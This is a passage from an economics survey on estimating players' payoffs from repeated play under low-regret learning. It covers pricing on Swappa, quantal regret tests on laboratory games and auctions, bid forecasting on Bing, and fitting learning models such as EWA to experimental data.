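In other respects the formula is very conservative. Lomys and Magnolfi simulated two sellers who used regret matching to choose among five prices. The sellers' costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, the 95% confidence region still included standard deviations as high as 9.3. After 4 million rounds, the region included only means between 2.83 and 3.15 and standard deviations between 0.83 and 1.61.

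The sellers had learned much faster than the guarantees required. In 500 simulations of 100,000 rounds each, their regret averaged about a hundredth of the allowance. When Lomys and Magnolfi based the allowance on these simulated regrets, 100,000 rounds were enough to locate the true values precisely. An analyst with real data could do the same only if they knew the players' algorithms well enough to simulate them convincingly.

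### Sellers of used smartphones

Lomys and Magnolfi applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace where independent sellers set prices for used phones. They collected daily iPhone listings from July to December 2023 and estimated the costs of the two largest sellers, whom they considered the most likely to use pricing algorithms.

The estimates needed several assumptions besides low regret. Each phone's cost is the price of the same model on Decluttr, a company that buys and resells used phones, plus a random amount with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The chance of a sale depends only on how the seller's price and rivals' prices compare with Decluttr's. Rivals' prices vary randomly from one observation to the next and don't respond to the seller. Sellers can work out what other prices would have earned.

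The last two assumptions narrow the results considerably. In this stable environment, good algorithms reduce regret in proportion to 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*. With 10,000 observations, those rates are 1/10,000 and 1/100, before other factors. But real rivals may be learning too, so their prices may not follow a fixed pattern. Lomys and Magnolfi report very similar results when they relax the assumptions about rivals' prices and about what sellers can work out.

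They estimate that the two sellers' average costs were $56 to $90 below Decluttr's prices. Average markups were between $21 and $51 per phone, or about 4% to 10% of the average price. For one popular version of the iPhone 13, the two sellers' markups were between $29 and $69, compared with $82 to $136 at Gazelle, a larger company that buys phones and resells them itself. The difference is less clear for older phones. For an iPhone 11, Gazelle's range of $58 to $83 overlaps with one seller's range of $52 to $76. Gazelle's figures are also approximate, because Lomys and Magnolfi had to assume that shipping, inspection and repairs added 10% to 30% to what Gazelle paid for a phone.

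The model may understate the Swappa sellers' markups because it treats each phone on each day as a separate decision. A phone that doesn't sell today can sell tomorrow, so a seller who thinks ahead will hold out for a higher price, which an analyst using this model would attribute to a higher cost. If a seller paid $400 for a phone and expects to get $430 for it later, the model's "cost" would be close to $430. Ignoring the value of spare capacity in construction auctions causes the same problem. The figures for Gazelle aren't affected, because they come from the prices at which it buys and sells, so this bias could account for part of the gap between the Swappa and Gazelle figures.

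The data were consistent with low regret, since for each seller some costs fitted the record. But this is a weak test, because the analyst chooses the costs to fit. A stronger test requires players whose payoffs the analyst already knows. Nisan and Noti used laboratory bidders of this kind to test *quantal regret*, which weights each possible value by the regret it implies instead of picking the value with the least regret.

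Low regret is also a poor assumption for firms that sacrifice short-term profit to keep prices high. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend their method mainly for markets with many independent sellers. They note that other researchers have proposed using departures from low regret to look for collusion.

### Information in the order of play

Regret doesn't depend on the order of the days. If Carol had started at $3 and then moved to $1.50, the rationalizable set would be the same. But an advertiser who moves from $1.50 to $3 and stays there has probably found that the extra clicks are worth more than the $3.50 they each cost, while one who moves the other way has probably found that they aren't. An analyst willing to assume that Carol was improving could therefore conclude that her value is above $3.50, which the regret inequalities alone can't establish.

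Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2021) use some of this information in an earlier version of *Estimation of Games under No Regret*. They assume that players eventually have low swap regret, and for each of several dates they estimate a set of possible parameter values from the record up to that date. If the regret allowances are right, every set contains the true parameters, so the analyst can keep only the values that appear in all of them. Early dates may add little, because players who have just started learning need a larger allowance.

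When a player does well, their play can also reveal less about their payoffs. The coffee sellers who took turns did better than they would have with any fixed action, so a wide range of costs fitted their record. In an extreme case described by Zhang and colleagues, a player has done so well that their total regret is −*K* for every action, where *K* is a large number. Low regret then can't be used to predict what they will do in roughly the next *K* rounds, because they could play badly throughout and still have no regret at the end.

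### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by letting the analyst pay players amounts that depend on their actions and observe how they respond. The players can use any learning rule that keeps regret low.

Suppose Alice earns 4 more by opening than by staying home when Bob is away, and the analyst wants to infer this difference. The analyst could pay her for staying home and raise the payment until she switches. But if she chooses by comparing what each action would have earned in total so far, she will keep opening for some time after staying home has become the better choice, and the payment at which she switches will be above 4.

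Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the payments continually against whatever the player does. The analyst might proceed as follows:

1. Offer Alice 5 for opening and 5 for staying home.
2. After each day, lower the payment for what she did by 0.1 and raise the other payment by 0.1.
3. Average the payments over the whole experiment. The amount by which the average payment for staying home exceeds the average payment for opening is the estimate.

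If Alice decides based on total past earnings, she opens for about 40 days, until the payments are 1 for opening and 9 for staying home. She then stays home for about 40 days, which brings the payments back to 5 and 5, and the cycle repeats. The payments differ by 8 when she first switches, but over each full cycle the difference averages 4, which is the right answer.

The method works because Alice and the analyst are in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which she tries to maximize her earnings and the analyst tries to minimize them. With the sum of the two payments fixed, the analyst does best by making both actions equally attractive to Alice, so the payments exactly offset the difference between her own payoffs from the two actions. In zero-sum games, the average play of low-regret players approaches equilibrium, even if their play never settles. The analyst doesn't need to know Alice's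 payoffs, because each adjustment to the payments depends only on what she did.

With several players, the analyst studies one player at a time and pays the others enough to hold them to chosen actions. By paying Bob first to stay home and then to open, the analyst would learn that opening earns Alice 4 more than staying home when Bob stays home and 2 less when he opens. Bob's presence therefore costs her 6. The payments create the variation in Bob's behaviour that came by chance from his nephew's help.

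Alice might still do so well while the analyst is studying Bob that she builds up negative regret, and she could then behave unpredictably when her own turn comes. Zhang and colleagues therefore send each player a signal that tells them either which action to hold or that they are now being studied. They assume that players have low regret after each signal separately.

The number of rounds needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where *ε* is now the permitted error in the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general. A player who acts on slightly wrong payoffs has little regret, so the analyst can't distinguish them from a player who really has those payoffs. If total regret after *T* rounds can be as high as $C\sqrt{T}$, the analyst needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds.

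The method suits small games in which someone can control the payments, such as an online platform dealing with its sellers. The number of rounds it needs also grows with the number of possible combinations of actions, and ten players with two actions each have 1,024. In the worst case, total payments grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The analyst must be able to offer payments up to twice the range of the players' own payoffs. The players must also take the payments as given, because a player who realised that current choices affect later payments could choose actions to mislead the analyst.

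## Which estimates hold up when they can be checked?

Nobody knows what a click was worth to the advertisers on Bing, so nobody can check how accurate the estimates of their values are. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so an analyst can treat one as unknown, estimate it from how people played and compare the estimate with the true value. Nisan and Noti (2018) did this with two sets of experiments in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, comparing equilibrium-based inference, minimum regret and their own method, *quantal regret*.

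### Averaging over the candidates

Their example comes from an experiment by Selten and Chmura (2008). One player chooses Up or Down, and a rival chooses Left or Right. The table gives the first player's payoffs, with one of them hidden as *x*, and how often each combination occurred in one session:

| | Rival plays Left | Rival plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | *x* (7% of rounds) | 0 (4%) |
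| **Down** | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

The rival played Left in 68% of rounds, so Up earns 0.68*x* on average and Down earns 9.32. The two must be equal in a mixed equilibrium, so the Nash estimate of *x* is 9.32/0.68, or 13.7, while the true payoff was 10.

To find the minimum-regret estimate, the analyst works out the player's regret at each candidate value. If *x* is below 13.7, Down is the better action, and regret is 1.03 − 0.07*x* per round. If *x* is above 13.7, Up is better, and regret is 0.61*x* − 8.29. Regret is therefore lowest at 13.7. Nisan and Noti consider only whole numbers, so the estimate is 13.

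The regret curve is lopsided. At the true value of 10, regret is 0.33, not much more than the minimum of 0.07. At 17.4, which is equally far from 13.7 on the other side, regret is 2.3. People make small mistakes more readily than large ones, so 10 is a much more believable value than 17.4. Quantal regret uses this by averaging all the candidates, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises:

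$$\hat x=\frac{\sum_x x\,e^{-\beta R(x)}}{\sum_x e^{-\beta R(x)}}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the regret if the payoff is *x*, and *β* sets how quickly the weights fall. With *β* = 3, the estimate is 10.2.

The analyst has to choose *β*. Nisan and Noti's rule of thumb is to set it so that extra regret of about 3% of a typical payoff cuts a candidate's weight by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. In the example, a *β* of 1 would give an estimate of 8.9 and a *β* of 10 would give 12.3, so getting as close as 10.2 involved some luck. As *β* grows, the estimate approaches the minimum-regret one.

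The Nash estimate depends only on how often the *rival* played Left. The player chose Up in just 11% of rounds, which suggests that Up was clearly worse, but this doesn't affect the estimate. It does affect the quantal regret estimate, because the player's own choices determine how steep the regret curve is on each side. If the player had chosen Up most of the time, the curve would have been steeper on the left and the average would have been higher.

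### Twelve small games

Selten and Chmura's data cover 108 sessions of 12 games with two actions per player. In each session, four people in each role played 200 rounds, with opponents reshuffled every round. Nisan and Noti pooled each session's choices, hid the game's eight payoffs one at a time, and considered values from 0 to 22 for the hidden one.

The root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 3.41 for Nash equilibrium, 3.25 for minimum regret and 2.29 for quantal regret. Their estimates were within 3 of the truth 69%, 75% and 82% of the time, respectively. Quantal regret had the smallest error in 11 of the 12 games, and in the other game all three methods had errors of about 1.

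In games with two players and two actions each, minimum regret and Nash equilibrium give the same estimate unless the analyst rounds it. This is because regret is lowest where the player would be indifferent between the two actions, which is also the equilibrium condition. Minimum regret did slightly better only because restricting its estimates to whole numbers usually moved them in the right direction, as it did from 13.7 to 13. When Nisan and Noti allowed candidates at intervals of 0.001, minimum regret's error rose to 3.41, the same as for Nash equilibrium, while quantal regret's error was still only 2.32. Quantal regret's improvement therefore comes from allowing for imperfect play rather than from dropping equilibrium.

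Minimum regret was more accurate than quantal regret in one comparison. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so an analyst who knows this can use both players' choices to estimate each payoff. With both players' choices used, the errors in those games were 2.35 for Nash equilibrium, 1.94 for quantal regret and 1.66 for minimum regret. Adding the two players' regrets gives a curve with a kink at each player's point of indifference, so the minimum regret estimate no longer has to match either player's Nash estimate.

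### Static models of imperfect players

If the gain comes from allowing for mistakes, an equilibrium model with mistakes might do just as well. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tested four such models on the same 108 sessions. One was quantal response equilibrium, with its noisy players, and these were the other three:

- In *action-sampling equilibrium*, each player recalls a few of the rivals' past choices (12 in this test) and best-responds to them.
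- In *payoff-sampling equilibrium*, each player recalls a few payoffs from each action (six in this test) and picks the action with the highest total.
- In *impulse-balance equilibrium*, players feel a pull towards the other action whenever it would have paid more, with losses counting double, and the pulls in the two directions balance.

In the example, under quantal response equilibrium with the amount of noise that best fits Selten and Chmura's data, a player who chooses Up in 11% of rounds must expect it to earn about 2 less than Down. So 0.68*x* is about 7.3, and the estimate of *x* is 10.8.

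| Method | Root mean square error | Average error | Within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

All four models clearly beat Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean square error, but its advantage was statistically significant only over impulse balance. The behavioural models were more often close to the truth but also made more very large errors. On these games, the best static models do about as well as quantal regret.

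The comparison somewhat favours the behavioural models. Their settings, such as the sample of 12 past choices, are the ones that best fit these same experiments given the true payoffs, which an analyst trying to infer payoffs wouldn't know. Noti set quantal regret's *β* by the rule of thumb, and choosing it for each game from the other 11 games didn't change the ranking. Quantal regret also has a practical advantage because the same procedure works for auctions, while each behavioural model needs a new derivation.

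None of the six methods uses the order of play. The results are therefore evidence about how to allow for mistakes, but they don't show whether modelling learning would help.

### Auctions that never settled

Nisan and Noti's second test used an experiment they had run with Yaniv, in which 120 people played advertisers. Groups of five competed for five ad positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and could change their bids at any time. In each group, the experimenters assigned the five bidders values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click.

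Half of the groups paid by the generalised second-price rule, like Carol the shoe seller, and the other half by the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, which charges each bidder for what their presence costs the others. Under VCG, bidding one's true value is best whatever the rivals do, so the equilibrium estimate of a bidder's value is their average bid. The second-price rule has many equilibria, and Nisan and Noti tried two established methods for it. One assumes that bidders reach the equilibrium with the same payments as under VCG, and the other assumes that each bidder's average bid is a best response to the distribution of rivals' bids.

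| Method | Error under VCG (coins) | Error under second-price rule (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Minimum relative regret | 7.15 | 11.06 |
| Minimum regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |

The candidate values ran from 1 to 60 coins. Ignoring the bids and guessing the midpoint, 30.5, for everyone would have given an error of 8.85. Under the second-price rule, both equilibrium methods had larger errors than that. So did minimum *relative* regret, the version that Nekipelov and colleagues used on the Bing data. This is a reason for caution about their estimate that advertisers bid about 60% of their value.

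Quantal regret did far better than the blind guess, so it was getting information from the bids. But it also pulls estimates towards the middle of the range, and the true values happened to lie fairly near the middle. An analyst of a real market may not know the plausible range so well. In the two-by-two games, Nisan and Noti found that quantal regret still worked well with a much wider range, but that a wider range required a higher *β*.

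The equilibrium methods were at a disadvantage because bidders changed their bids more and more often as the session went on. Under the second-price rule, only 13% of auctions had bids that fitted the first method's equilibrium without adjustment. Discarding the first half of each session as a settling-in period reduced the two equilibrium methods' errors to about 8 coins, but it also reduced quantal regret's error to 4.46. Under VCG, it didn't help the equilibrium method.

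In an earlier study of the same auctions, Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, examined who had regret. It fell over time for everyone, as it should if people were learning. But in the second half of the session, bidders with the highest value were still losing less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value were losing more than half. The low-value bidders kept bidding too much for prominent positions that weren't worth the price to them. (In coins their losses were less dramatic, since they had little to gain in the first place.)

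Nekipelov and colleagues took high regret in the Bing data as a sign that an advertiser was still learning, but it might also mean that the advertiser valued clicks less than its rivals did. The laboratory experiment assigned values at random, so the difference there can't be due to the kind of people who got low ones. The difference may be smaller among professional advertisers using software than among people in a 25-minute experiment.

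Overbidding also biases the estimates. Under the second-price rule, the minimum-regret estimate of the lowest value was on average 137% of the true value. Dividing each bidder's estimate by a factor of this kind, chosen according to the position the bidder usually won, greatly reduced the errors. But Nisan and Noti calculated the factors from the true values, so the improvement is an upper limit on what an analyst who doesn't know those values could achieve.

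Equilibrium-based inference has also passed a test of this kind. Bajari and Hortacsu used first-price auction experiments to compare the values implied by four models with the values that the experimenters had assigned. The standard equilibrium formula came quite close to the true distribution once they allowed each bidder to have a different distribution of bids. In place of one $G$ and $g$ for everyone, the formula becomes

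$$v_i = b_i + \frac{1}{\sum_{j\ne i} g_j(b_i)/G_j(b_i)}$$

where *j* runs over bidder *i*'s rivals. They admit that they discovered this improvement by accident and that it isn't obvious why the bidders should differ, since the experimenters had drawn everyone's values in the same way. One possibility is that some people enjoy winning. The modified formula also needs many bids from each person. Still, seeing all the bids after every auction should have made it easier for these bidders to form correct beliefs.

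### Forecasting the next bids

With market data, an analyst can't check a payoff estimate but can check a forecast. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of hourly bids by thousands of advertisers on Bing. They first estimated each advertiser's value per click by quantal regret. They then compared several rules for how an advertiser with that value would bid. Their main one was *gradient learning*, in which the advertiser moves the bid in whichever direction would have raised profit in the last hour, and moves further when the gain would have been larger:

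$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\eta\,u_t'(b_t)$$

Here $u_t'(b_t)$ is the extra profit per unit increase in the bid, and *η* is a step size that Noti and Syrgkanis fitted to each advertiser's past bids.

In the first test, they fitted the models to the first 90% of each advertiser's record and forecast the remaining hours, about 20 on average. For the second, they wanted conditions to change. They chose 762 days, from 260 advertisers, on which daytime bids were clearly higher than night-time bids. They fitted the models only to the nights and forecast the 12 daytime hours. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid:

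| How the model forecasts bids | Last tenth of the record | Daytime, from nights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the last hour, with a penalty for large changes | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Best response to all past hours | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Halfway to the best response to the last hour | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Past bids only (a machine-learning method called a random forest) | 10.4% | 20.3% |

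The two columns aren't comparable with each other, because the forecasts cover different numbers of hours.

In the first test, gradient learning had less than half the error of immediate best response. Most of this advantage seems to come from predicting that bids change slowly. Adding a penalty for large changes cut the error of best response from 27.4% to 11.8%, while adding a memory of all past hours cut it only to 23.8%. The random forest used no information about profits and did better than any of the economic models.

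When conditions changed, the forecasts based only on past bids stayed near the night-time level, while gradient learning followed the bids upwards. Its advantage over immediate best response was much smaller than before, at 3.2 percentage points, but still statistically significant. Noti and Syrgkanis also gave a neural network the data on clicks and costs, and its error was only slightly higher than gradient learning's. Much of the benefit therefore came from having market information, whichever model used it.

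Immediate best response is also a rather weak stand-in for equilibrium-based inference. It assumes that advertisers reoptimise every hour in response to the previous hour, whereas equilibrium models usually assume that they respond to a stable distribution of rivals' bids. All the economic models also used the same value estimates, so the test compares theories of how advertisers adjust their bids, not methods of estimating values.

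Hartline describes the method as better than classical ones at predicting counterfactual behaviour, for example when supply changes. Noti and Syrgkanis ran a narrower test. The auction's rules didn't change between night and day. The models also received data on clicks and costs from each daytime hour before forecasting the next one, so they didn't have to predict how rivals would react. Someone forecasting the effect of a new rule before its introduction wouldn't have this data. And because Noti and Syrgkanis selected days on which bids rose, their test can't show how often gradient learning would predict a rise that didn't happen.

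The forecasts improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis changed the assumed payoffs so that each advertiser could value the visibility of its ads as well as profit from clicks. In the first test, this reduced the average error from 12.0% to 10.8% and improved the forecasts for 68% of advertisers. They take this as strong evidence that advertisers value visibility. But an advertiser that kept its ads in a certain position out of habit could produce similar bids, and the habit might not survive a change in the rules.

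### A guarantee for changing prices

*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) proves how well an analyst can forecast choices when prices change, but does not test this on data. In its model, an advertiser repeatedly chooses among *k* options, such as ad positions. Everyone sees each option's price in each round. The options' average values stay fixed, but the analyst never observes them.

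Suppose Carol has no regret. She buys the top position when it costs $5 a day more than the lower one, but not when it costs $9 more, so it must be worth between $5 and $9 a day more to her. If it costs $6 more today, most values in that range would make it worth buying, so the analyst predicts that she will buy it. If she doesn't, the range shrinks to between $5 and $6. A wrong forecast therefore rules out many of the remaining values, which limits how often the analyst can be badly wrong.

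The general method works in the same way. The analyst keeps every combination of values that fits the choices so far, given a limit on regret, and predicts the option that is best for the largest share of them. Alaei and colleagues judge the forecasts by how much an advertiser would lose by following them, because nobody can predict a choice between two equally good options. If the advertiser's own total regret after *T* rounds is at most $f(T)$, the total regret from following the forecasts is at most of order

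$$k^4\,(f(T)+1)\ln T$$

This grows slowly with the number of rounds but very quickly with the number of options. With values between 0 and 1, ten options, a million rounds and an advertiser with no regret, the formula gives about 138,000, or 0.14 per round, ignoring any constant factor. Alaei and colleagues don't know whether a better method exists.

The guarantee covers any change in costs, such as a new minimum price. It wouldn't cover a redesigned page on which the top position attracted twice as many clicks, because the value of that position would change. The analyst also can't predict how an advertiser, even one who never makes a mistake, will choose between two options that were always too expensive if both become affordable at once.

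## How is a learning rule fitted to a sequence of moves?

Noti and Syrgkanis had to estimate what a click was worth to each advertiser before they could test how advertisers adjust their bids. When the payoffs are known, as in a laboratory, an analyst can use the order of moves to find out how people learn. Most studies of this kind concern three learning rules, one of which contains versions of the other two.

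### Three rules

Under *reinforcement learning*, people repeat what has paid off. Each action *j* has a score, $A_j$. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, write the score after round *t* as

$$A_j(t)=\phi A_j(t-1)+I_j(t)\,\pi_j(t)$$

Here $\pi_j(t)$ is what action *j* earns against the others' moves in round *t*, $I_j(t)$ is 1 if the player chose *j* and 0 otherwise, and *φ* is the share of the old score that carries over. The player then picks each action with probability proportional to its score. Someone who learns this way doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance, or even that there are other players.

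In *fictitious play*, players best-respond to how often their rivals have made each move. A weighted version counts recent rounds more heavily. An analyst who fits the rule to real people has to add noise. The strict rule gives zero probability to any move that isn't a best response, so a single slip would be enough to reject it.

Camerer and Ho (1997), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combine the two ideas. In *experience-weighted attraction* (EWA), $N(t)$ measures how much experience the player has built up, and each action's score depends on it:

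$$N(t)=\rho N(t-1)+1$$

$$A_j(t)=\frac{\phi N(t-1)A_j(t-1)+\big[\delta+(1-\delta)I_j(t)\big]\pi_j(t)}{N(t)}$$

The probability of choosing *j* in the next round is then

$$P_j(t+1)=\frac{e^{\theta A_j(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\theta A_k(t)}}$$

The most important parameter is *δ*, the weight players give to what an unchosen action would have earned. *φ* and *ρ* control how fast old payoffs and old experience fade, and *θ* is the player's sensitivity to differences in score.

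If *δ* and *ρ* are both 0, $N$ is 1 after every round and the formula for the score becomes the reinforcement formula. (Choice probabilities still depend on scores exponentially, not proportionally, so this is only a version of the original rule.)

If *δ* is 1 and *φ* equals *ρ*, an action's score is a weighted average of what it would have earned against each of the rival's past moves. This average equals the action's expected payoff under the beliefs of weighted fictitious play. As *θ* grows, the player becomes almost certain to choose the best response.

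### Two days by hand

In the coffee game with a cost of 6, Alice earns 4 by opening when Bob is away, −2 by opening when he is there, and 0 by staying home. Suppose both open on day 1, both stay home on day 2, and Alice opens on day 3. All scores and $N$ start at 0, *θ* is 0.5 and *φ* is 1. Alice's score for staying home is always 0, so only her score for opening changes:

| | Reinforcement (*δ* = 0, *ρ* = 0) | In between (*δ* = ½, *ρ* = ½) | Noisy fictitious play (*δ* = 1, *ρ* = 1) |
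|---|---|---|---|
| Score for opening after day 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Score for opening after day 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of opening on day 3 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Likelihood of all three moves | 0.098 | 0.183 | 0.228 |

After day 1, all three rules give Alice a 27% chance of opening on day 2 and a 73% chance of staying home. When she stays home, she misses a payoff of 4. Under reinforcement learning, the missed payoff has no effect. With *δ* at ½, half of it counts, so the total is −2 + 2 = 0. Under fictitious play, all of it counts, and the score is (−2 + 4)/2 = 1.

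The *likelihood* of a rule is the probability it assigns to the whole record. For fictitious play it is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.62, or 0.228. For the mixed equilibrium, in which Alice opens on two-thirds of days, it is 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.148, which is higher than for reinforcement learning but lower than for fictitious play. If Alice had stayed home on day 3, reinforcement learning would have had the highest likelihood. With a real record, the analyst multiplies the probabilities over every round and player and searches for the parameter values that make the product largest.

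Only day 3 helps to tell the rules apart, because they all made the same predictions for days 1 and 2.

A fixed payment can also distinguish fictitious play from reinforcement learning. Suppose someone paid Alice an extra 10 every day, whatever she did. Under fictitious play, her choices wouldn't change, because the payment adds the same amount to both scores. Under reinforcement learning, opening on day 1 would score 8 while staying home would still score 0, so her chance of opening again would rise from 27% to 98%. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs usually doesn't affect play, but it does affect reinforcement learners. An analyst who fits reinforcement learning therefore needs to know how participants judge their earnings, as well as the amounts. A participant who earns 3 may treat it as a reward, or as a disappointment if they expected 5.

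### How well the rules predict

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find in which people played a game with a single, mixed equilibrium for at least 100 rounds. They simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement rule with one parameter consistently predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did, and letting the simulated players forget old payoffs improved the predictions. But Sarin and Vahid report that a different one-parameter rule, in which players keep a running assessment of what each action will pay, explains behaviour in such games better.

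Those experimenters had chosen games for their own reasons, and equilibrium predicted play less accurately in some experimenters' games than in others'. Erev, Roth and colleagues therefore drew games at random in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007). Each game had two players with two actions each, a constant total payoff and only a mixed equilibrium. Fixed pairs played each game for 500 rounds. The researchers fitted the models to 30 games, then used them to predict how often players would choose each action in ten new games.

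| Model | Mean squared error, fitted games | Mean squared error, new games | Worth how many pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0223 | 0.0274 | 13.6 |
| Noisy fictitious play | 0.0239 | 0.0287 | 8.9 |
| EWA | 0.0211 | 0.0284 | 8.7 |
| Impulse balance | 0.0333 | 0.0293 | 6.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.0389 | 0.0572 | 0.8 |

The last column gives the number of other pairs one would have to watch playing a game for their average behaviour to predict a new pair's behaviour as well as the model does. For Nash equilibrium, that number is less than one. Even in the last 100 rounds, it was only 1.4.

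The learning rules differ little in accuracy. Pairs playing the same game varied so much that even predicting the true average for each game would have given an error of about 0.0255. Reinforcement learning's error was within 0.002 of that and EWA's within 0.003, while equilibrium's was 0.032 higher. EWA, which has the most parameters, fitted the first 30 games best but did not predict the new ones best.

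Impulse balance came within 0.004, although it is a static model with no learning. Predicting overall choice shares better than Nash equilibrium does is therefore weak evidence that people follow a particular learning rule, or that learning is what matters.

Predicting each move separately is a more demanding test. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, fitted several models to 70% of the participants in seven sets of experiments, then predicted the choices of the other 30%. The table shows how often the action that each model considered most likely was the one the participant chose:

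| Game | EWA | Reinforcement | Weighted fictitious play | Quantal response | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a mixed equilibrium | 36% | 33% | 34% | 35% | 21% |
| "Continental divide" | 47% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| Matching the group's median | 79% | 74% | 82% | 49% | 14% |
| Patent races | 65% | 65% | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| All seven sets together | 49% | 46% | 40% | 36% | – |

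In the continental divide game, seven people each choose a number from 1 to 14, and their payoffs depend on their own choice and the group's median. The game has two pure equilibria, at 3 and 12. All five groups that started with a median below 7 drifted towards the low equilibrium, and all five that started above 7 drifted towards the high one. A learning model can track each group's drift, while quantal response equilibrium makes the same prediction in every round.

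In the games with a mixed equilibrium, the kind Erev and Roth studied, learning models had almost no advantage over quantal response equilibrium. EWA gave the moves people made an average probability of 23.6%, and quantal response gave them 23.3% (geometric means calculated from the reported likelihoods). Much of the improvement over Nash equilibrium in such games may come from allowing for mistakes, as it did when Noti tested static models of imperfect players.

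The learning models also had the advantage of using each participant's own earlier choices. If someone repeats an action out of habit, a reinforcement rule will predict it well, even if payoffs did not influence the choice. Camerer and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions in other work by simulating whole paths of play.

A *self-tuning* version of EWA leaves only *θ* to estimate and lets the other parameters change with the player's experience. For instance, if a rival makes the same move nine times and then a new one, *φ* falls to 0.19, so the player largely discards the old scores. With all seven sets combined, this version predicted 51% of choices correctly, slightly more than the full EWA model. A rule that fits many games with one estimated parameter is less likely to be fitting noise.

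Camerer and Ho's original tests on three data sets show why predicting new data matters. Reinforcement learning often fitted the estimation data better than belief-based rules such as fictitious play, but predicted the remaining data worse. Estimates of *δ* were generally around 0.5, between the values for reinforcement learning and fictitious play.

### Can the data tell the rules apart?

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed a known learning rule, then checked whether each of four statistical methods could identify that rule from the players' choices. All four had difficulty. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, cite this difficulty and lack of space as reasons for saying little about such estimates in their review of the field.

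One cause of the difficulty is that rules built on quite different psychology can move behaviour in the same direction. Suppose a player chooses the first of two actions with probability *p*, and it currently earns *d* more on average than the second. Under reinforcement learning with no forgetting and proportional choice, the average change in *p* per round is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{Q}$$

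where *Q* is the sum of the two scores. Under noisy fictitious play, after *t* rounds, it is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{t}\left[\theta d-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Both formulas contain $p(1-p)d$, the *replicator dynamic*, a model from evolutionary biology in which whatever does better than average becomes more common. The logarithm pulls *p* back towards 50%, because noisy players never abandon an action completely. Otherwise the formulas differ mainly in speed. If payoffs average 3 per round, *Q* is about 3*t*, so a fictitious player with *θ* = 1 responds to payoffs three times as fast.

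*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins 2002) proves more generally that if reinforcement learners also experiment occasionally, choices under reinforcement learning and stochastic fictitious play both move, on average, according to a modified replicator dynamic. In many cases the two rules end up in the same place. An analyst who looks only at where play settles, or at choice shares over hundreds of rounds, will then find it hard to tell which rule the players used.

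The rules' predictions still differ from one round to the next, as they did on Alice's third day, but people's choices are noisy. If one rule gives Alice a 50% chance of opening on a typical day and the other gives her 55%, it takes about 600 days on average before the record favours the true rule by 20 to 1. If the chances are 27% and 62%, it takes about 12 days.

Changing one parameter can also have the same effect as changing another. If *ρ* is ½, $N$ goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and soon settles near 2. From then on, only the ratio of *θ* to $N$ affects choices, so a player with *ρ* = ½ and *θ* = 1 behaves just like one with *ρ* = 0 and *θ* = ½. Cabrales and García-Fontes prove that, apart from some special cases, unlimited data would identify the parameters of EWA. But in their simulations, they couldn't get reasonably precise estimates of the parameters that govern $N$. This is a problem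 because *ρ* is one of the two parameters that distinguish reinforcement learning from fictitious play.

They also point out that people who quickly work out the best way to play leave little evidence of how they learned it. Once Alice has the square to herself, she opens every day and Bob never does. Almost any learning rule predicts this, so another year of data would do little to show which one they used.

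### When people differ

Many studies fit a single set of parameters to all players. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that if players' parameters differ, this can strongly bias comparisons between learning models towards reinforcement learning.

Suppose many sellers play the coffee game and all learn by fictitious play. Half start out convinced that rivals usually stay home, and half that rivals usually open. Their beliefs change slowly, so for a long time sellers in one group open on 80% of days and those in the other on 20%. If the analyst pools all the sellers, those who opened yesterday have a 68% chance of opening today, and those who stayed home have a 32% chance.

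A fictitious-play model with the same parameters for everyone can't explain this, because it makes the same prediction for any two sellers whose rivals made the same moves, whatever the sellers did themselves. A reinforcement rule can explain it as long as payoffs are positive, because it then predicts that people tend to repeat what they did before. The analyst would wrongly conclude that success had reinforced the sellers' choices, when yesterday's choice only showed which group a seller belonged to.

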